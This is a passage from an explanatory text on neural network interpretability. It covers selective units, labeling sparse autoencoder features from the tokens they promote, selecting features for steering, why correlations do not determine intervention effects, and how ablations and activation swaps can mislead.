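Discouraging selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than 2 per cent on a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, another network lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2 per cent when selectivity fell by a factor of about 20. Directions other than single units also became less selective, so the selectivity had not simply moved to them. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

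These networks show that good classification doesn't require highly selective units. An ordinary network could still rely on such units, because it may work differently from one trained to do without them. Their role can also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing them did more damage early in training than later.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue more generally that researchers should use intuitions about single units as starting points for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that a causal claim needs a stable unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure. Many SAE features would probably not meet even the stability requirement, since they don't reappear when researchers retrain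 the SAE.

### Labels from the words a feature promotes

If top inputs describe only half of a feature, a label could instead start from the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. A language model's last step multiplies its final state by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token a score. Applying the same step directly to a feature's direction $d_f$ shows which tokens the feature promotes:

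$$w = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(d_f)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model normally applies to its state before this step. The calculation needs no input texts. The other method amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 short random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most. With both methods, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

They compared these labels with ordinary ones from top inputs, using 12,160 units and SAE features from four language models. Each label took two tests:

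- For activations, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five neutral ones. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
- For outputs, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge read the label and chose which of the three sets of texts it described, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

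Labels from top inputs generally did better on activations, and labels from promoted words did better on outputs. The margins were often wide, reaching 15 to 30 per cent. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combinations improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent. The main exception was on activations, where a more elaborate method remained slightly ahead. It writes several labels from top inputs and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

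The activation test was easy because neutral sentences, like random negatives, seldom expose a label that is too broad. The results are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for judging how accurate the labels are. The output methods can describe a feature only in words from the model's vocabulary, which doesn't suit a feature for something like a token's position in the text. Reading the direction directly also works less well in early layers, because their output goes through much more processing before the final step.

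The researchers also read both labels for 100 SAE features of Gemma 2. In 41 cases the labels were similar. In 23 the promoted words described a broader version of the concept in the top inputs, and in another 23 the labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as bidding and war. In the remaining 13 the labels had no clear relation. All the labels in this sample had already passed both tests, so a random sample would probably contain more poor labels.

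The words a feature promotes can also help find activating inputs that the original pool lacked. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the two output methods to write texts that might activate 1,850 "dead" features, for which Neuronpedia listed no activating text. They found at least one activating text for 62 per cent of the features in one kind of layer state and 9 per cent in another. Most of these texts were a start marker followed by a single token. Ordinary writing doesn't look like that, so some of these features may never be active in normal use.

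### Choosing features for steering

People who want a model to write about a topic often look for a feature whose top inputs concern that topic and amplify it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show why this often fails. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are also among those 20. The *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model favour them:

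$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the most favoured of the 20 tokens, and $r$ is its rank among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary. If that token's probability rises from near 0 to 0.8, making it the top-ranked token, the score is about 0.8.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 was strongly active on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. Amplifying the feature moderately did not make the model write "primary", and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

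In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two models, few features scored highly on both measures. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. But a feature can have a low input score even if its top inputs share a pattern. The bidding feature, for example, would score low because it promotes "war" rather than "bid", even if an observer could easily describe its inputs.

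Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often the promoted tokens appeared in the generated texts. That result is partly circular, since the output score already measures whether amplifying a feature promotes those tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, is a better check because it measures whether the text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instructions.

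| Method on AxBench | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, in the benchmark's original results | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, when Arad and colleagues reran the test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but that figure compares their filtered features with the benchmark's original results. In their rerun, filtering raised the score by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. Selecting features by their effect on the output clearly helped, but prompting the model still worked much better.

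*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several tasks, that choosing the features most strongly associated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer a model. It suggests also using features produced by feature splitting, which may steer about as well even though they don't have the highest association scores.

### Why an association doesn't determine an effect

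*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) argues that better statistics on the same activations would not solve this problem in general. In one example, a state has two numbers that are always equal across ordinary inputs, $(x, x)$, and the output depends only on the second. The first number still predicts the output perfectly on those inputs. A regression on it implies that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it alone does not change the output.

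The problem of fur and grass also arises inside the network. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of it, in which two functions give the same output for every state that ordinary inputs produce but respond differently when an edit moves the state in a direction in which those inputs never vary it. No statistic calculated from the ordinary data can then determine the size of the edit's effect, or even whether it raises or lowers the output.

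A researcher with access to the network can calculate what the data leave open. For a small edit $\Delta$ to the state $H$, the average effect on the output $F$ is approximately

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\bigr]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the state. If the output rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in one number, then an edit that lowers that number by 2 has an estimated effect of −0.2.

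Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models with eleven tasks. In one example, Gemma 2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by a standard importance measure barely changed this probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so the aggregate results matter more. When removing a feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted its direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the regression.

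The second range is below 50 per cent partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The regression read only the last token of each prompt, so it predicted no effect for features that were active only on earlier tokens. The gradient stayed accurate for edits about as large as a feature's strongest observed activation, but at five times that size it was badly wrong for most features.

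### Used by one output and not another

An intervention tests a feature's effect on a particular output. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE on the network's 256-number summary of each event and found features that they labeled with properties such as the event's brightness and the quality of the detector's signal. The labels had passed tests on new data and comparisons with matched controls.

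Removing the features, one at a time or in groups, barely changed the predicted direction, but replacing the entire summary with its mean turned the prediction by an average of 56 degrees. The part of the network that predicts the direction reads only this summary, so it couldn't have recovered the missing information from elsewhere.

The researchers then kept the summary unchanged and trained a second output to predict how wrong the direction would be. Removing features for quality and brightness did affect this output. The summary therefore represented brightness throughout, but whether the network used brightness depended on which output they tested.

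### When interventions mislead

An intervention can also create a route from a feature to the output that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen when a researcher swaps activations along a single direction. As a made-up example with their two landmarks, suppose part of a network has two units, whose activations are (2, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−2, 0) for the Colosseum. The first unit has no effect on later layers. The second unit would push the answer towards "Paris" if it were active, but it is 0 for both prompts. The answer normally comes from another part of the network, which contributes +1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. A positive total means "Paris" and a negative total means "Rome".

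The direction (0.71, 0.71) has an activation of 1.41 for the Eiffel Tower and −1.41 for the Colosseum. Swapping the first value into the Colosseum prompt gives

$$(-2, 0) + 2.83 \times (0.71, 0.71) \approx (0, 2)$$

The second unit is now 2, so the total is −1 + 2 = 1 and the model answers "Paris". The direction combines the first unit, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the answer, with the second, which could affect the answer but never differs between the prompts. It therefore only appears to store the landmark's location. Swapping both units together would reveal the mistake, because the state would become (2, 0). The second unit would stay at 0, and the model would still answer "Rome".

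Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a real language model that had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to. Swapping along one direction changed the answer, even though the direction was in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in layers between two communicating parts of a model. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most, because the search selects for the size of the effect, however the direction produces it. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method, because in the same task they also found a direction that further experiments confirmed the model uses.

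Strong amplification calls for similar caution. To calculate the output score, Arad and colleagues added ten times the highest activation that any feature had on the prompt. A large effect at that level shows that a feature can affect the output, but not that it does so at its ordinary activations.

Removing a feature can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is to miss a feature that the network does use. Suppose two units both respond to fur and the next layer takes the larger of their activations. Removing either unit changes nothing because the other still responds, so the network fails to detect fur only when both are removed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that such redundancy may explain some of the conflicting results on selective units. They cite a study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing single units suggested that selectivity didn't matter, but removing increasing numbers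 of units together suggested that it did. Testing combinations takes far more computation than testing single features, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs.

A backup may be inactive until the part it replaces is removed. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) that found this in large language models, where removing an earlier part of the network activated later parts that were normally inactive on the task. Comparing activations on ordinary inputs would not reveal such a backup. To test for one, a researcher can remove the earlier part while holding the later parts at their previous values, so that they can't compensate, and see whether the output changes.
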